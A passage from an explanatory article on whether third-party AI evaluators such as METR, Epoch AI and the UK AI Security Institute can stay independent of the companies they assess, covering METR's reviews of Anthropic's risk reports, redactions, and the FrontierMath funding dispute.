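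AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar that company's competitors from doing so. This could matter for Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would let the work go ahead. The stake would give Goodfire a reason to be too hard on OpenAI, whereas the usual worry is that evaluators are too lenient. Bak-Coleman says that nothing public shows Anthropic controlling Goodfire, so this is a conflict of interest and not evidence of a biased report.

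He also complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it can't stop companies from using future access to pressure evaluators. METR has the same gap in its donor disclosures, because it names many of its supporters but not what they own. METR doesn't seem to have published a reply to either critic.

### What METR reported about Anthropic

METR's reports on Anthropic are the best evidence against the charge that METR is unwilling to criticize AI companies. In May 2026, METR published a review (METR 2026) of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Anthropic's models posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. It later published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and described how the two reviews differed.

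METR published two more documents on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. In its August risk report, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic expressed less certainty in the confidential version that METR read, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

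METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on expectations for future models, not on current ones.

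In its other document, its own assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which METR estimated was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

Investors may have liked that headline estimate, since a company that improves its product twice as fast is worth more, so the estimate is weak evidence of METR's independence. METR's criticism of the August report is better evidence, because Anthropic gained nothing when an outsider showed that the company had given the public a more reassuring figure than its private analysis supported.

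METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. METR wrote that this left the public relying on its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

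That reason could well be sincere, since Anthropic would want to keep such details from OpenAI even if they weren't embarrassing. But readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or a reputation. The redactions have also become more important as METR's access has grown. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what had been removed, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions.

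The most worrying detail is that Anthropic dropped one of METR's checks partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Perhaps there was a good reason, but outsiders would especially want to see this information from a company that talks so much about safety.

### The FrontierMath dispute

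METR could at least tell readers what it had agreed to, but the research group Epoch AI once signed a contract that kept it from revealing who had paid for its work. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped create. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper saying that OpenAI had supported the project.

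Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark hadn't known that OpenAI funded it. When this came out in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open and said its contract had prevented disclosure until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI had also received most of the problems and their solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train its models on them.

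No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the promise. But it had paid for the benchmark, seen most of the answers and announced its own score, while the people who wrote the questions didn't know who was paying. Any of them who would have refused to write problems for an AI company had no chance to do so.

Epoch promised to tell contributors from the start about funding and about who could see their work. It published an account of what OpenAI owned and could see, and withheld from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems so that it could check for unfair advantages. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 itself and published a score of about 10%, well below the one reported by OpenAI, its funder. The gap doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and Epoch had changed the set of problems, but Epoch acted as an independent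 evaluator should by publishing the lower score.

Epoch still takes money from large AI companies. Its experience suggests that an evaluator can do this and test honestly if it is free to name its funder, keep some of the test answers secret and publish disappointing results.

### How the evaluators compare

A government institute avoids some of these problems. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), so no company can cut its budget. It sets its own testing priorities, which have included chemical, biological and cyber misuse, AI's effects on individuals and society, and systems that act autonomously. But it was set up to test models that companies agree to share, and it withholds some results for security or commercial confidentiality. The government that funds it also plans to use AI in public services. Ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic on this in February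 2025, the same day they changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name.

The table scores METR, Accenture and the British institute on the features that seemed to separate the Health Effects Institute from the industry fronts.

| Feature | METR | Accenture | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of topics | Partial. It controls its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic dropped one planned check | Doubtful, since Anthropic pays and no standards exist | Mostly |
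| Right to publish | Yes for conclusions, but Anthropic can redact the evidence | Not known | Partial |
| Data access | Deep, but Anthropic can refuse requests or end it | Apparently deep, on Anthropic's terms | Depends on agreements with companies |
| Plural funding | Many donors, but no sign that they want opposite results | No | No, though the money is independent of the companies |
| Acceptance by opponents | No | No sign of it yet | Largely untested |

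METR scores better than Accenture on almost everything that outsiders can check, even though much more money is going into the Accenture arrangement. METR's critics want opposite things. Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to restrain it, while the Foundation for Freedom Online thinks METR helps Anthropic to spread fear. No change to METR's funding would therefore satisfy everyone, although being criticized from both sides doesn't make METR right.

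A second team, chosen by neither Anthropic nor METR, could test METR's estimate without publishing Anthropic's secrets. The team would read the redacted evidence under a confidentiality agreement and report whether the evidence supports a factor of two. It should include someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated and someone who thinks Anthropic is hiding it. Harvard took a similar risk with its air pollution data in the Six Cities dispute, and its critics among the car makers largely accepted the result.
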